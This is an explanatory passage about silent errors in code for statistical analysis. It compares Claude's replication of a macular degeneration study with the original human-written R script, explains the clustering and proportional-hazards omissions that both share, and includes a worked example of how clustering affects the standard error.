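The researchers caught these mistakes. One of them, with six years' experience of clinical data analysis, compared every result with the published values and read the code wherever they differed. The author of the original analysis then confirmed the findings. A scientist with a new dataset has no published values to help locate errors. The method could also miss errors that didn't change the numbers, or that were already in the published analysis.

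The result comes from one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned. Newer models may follow a plan more closely, but messier data would give any model more chances to make mistakes.

### Silent errors in code written by people

The original R script, which people had written before these tools existed, also contained an error that didn't stop it from running. Wu and colleagues found that it didn't account for *clustering* by patient, the tendency of measurements from the same person to resemble each other. The script's results had appeared in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, a leading journal in the field.

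Suppose researchers measure both eyes of 100 patients, the correlation between a patient's two eyes is 0.5, and a program treats all 200 eyes as independent. For estimating an average, the 200 eyes provide only as much information as 200/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 133 independent ones. The true standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times the value the program calculates. The average itself doesn't change, so it doesn't look wrong. In the macular degeneration study, too, ignoring this correlation mainly affects how certain the results appear and doesn't by itself overturn them.

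The script also assumed that each factor has the same proportional effect throughout the years of follow-up, but several important variables violated this assumption.

Claude made the same omissions without having seen the script. None of its original runs allowed for clustering or tested the assumption of proportional effects, and only one mentioned that assumption. Comparing the results with the published values couldn't reveal these omissions, because the reference had the same faults. When the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic tests, Claude ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

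O'Brien and colleagues point to worse cases, in which people's coding errors forced researchers to retract published findings in healthcare and public policy. The experts who wrote the MOOSE input files also made silent sign errors in about 15% of them. Neither the surveys nor the clinical study compared AI-written code with code that people wrote for the same task, so they can't show which has more silent errors. But an agent can write in minutes code that used to take a researcher weeks, and those weeks gave the researcher many chances to notice that a number looked wrong.
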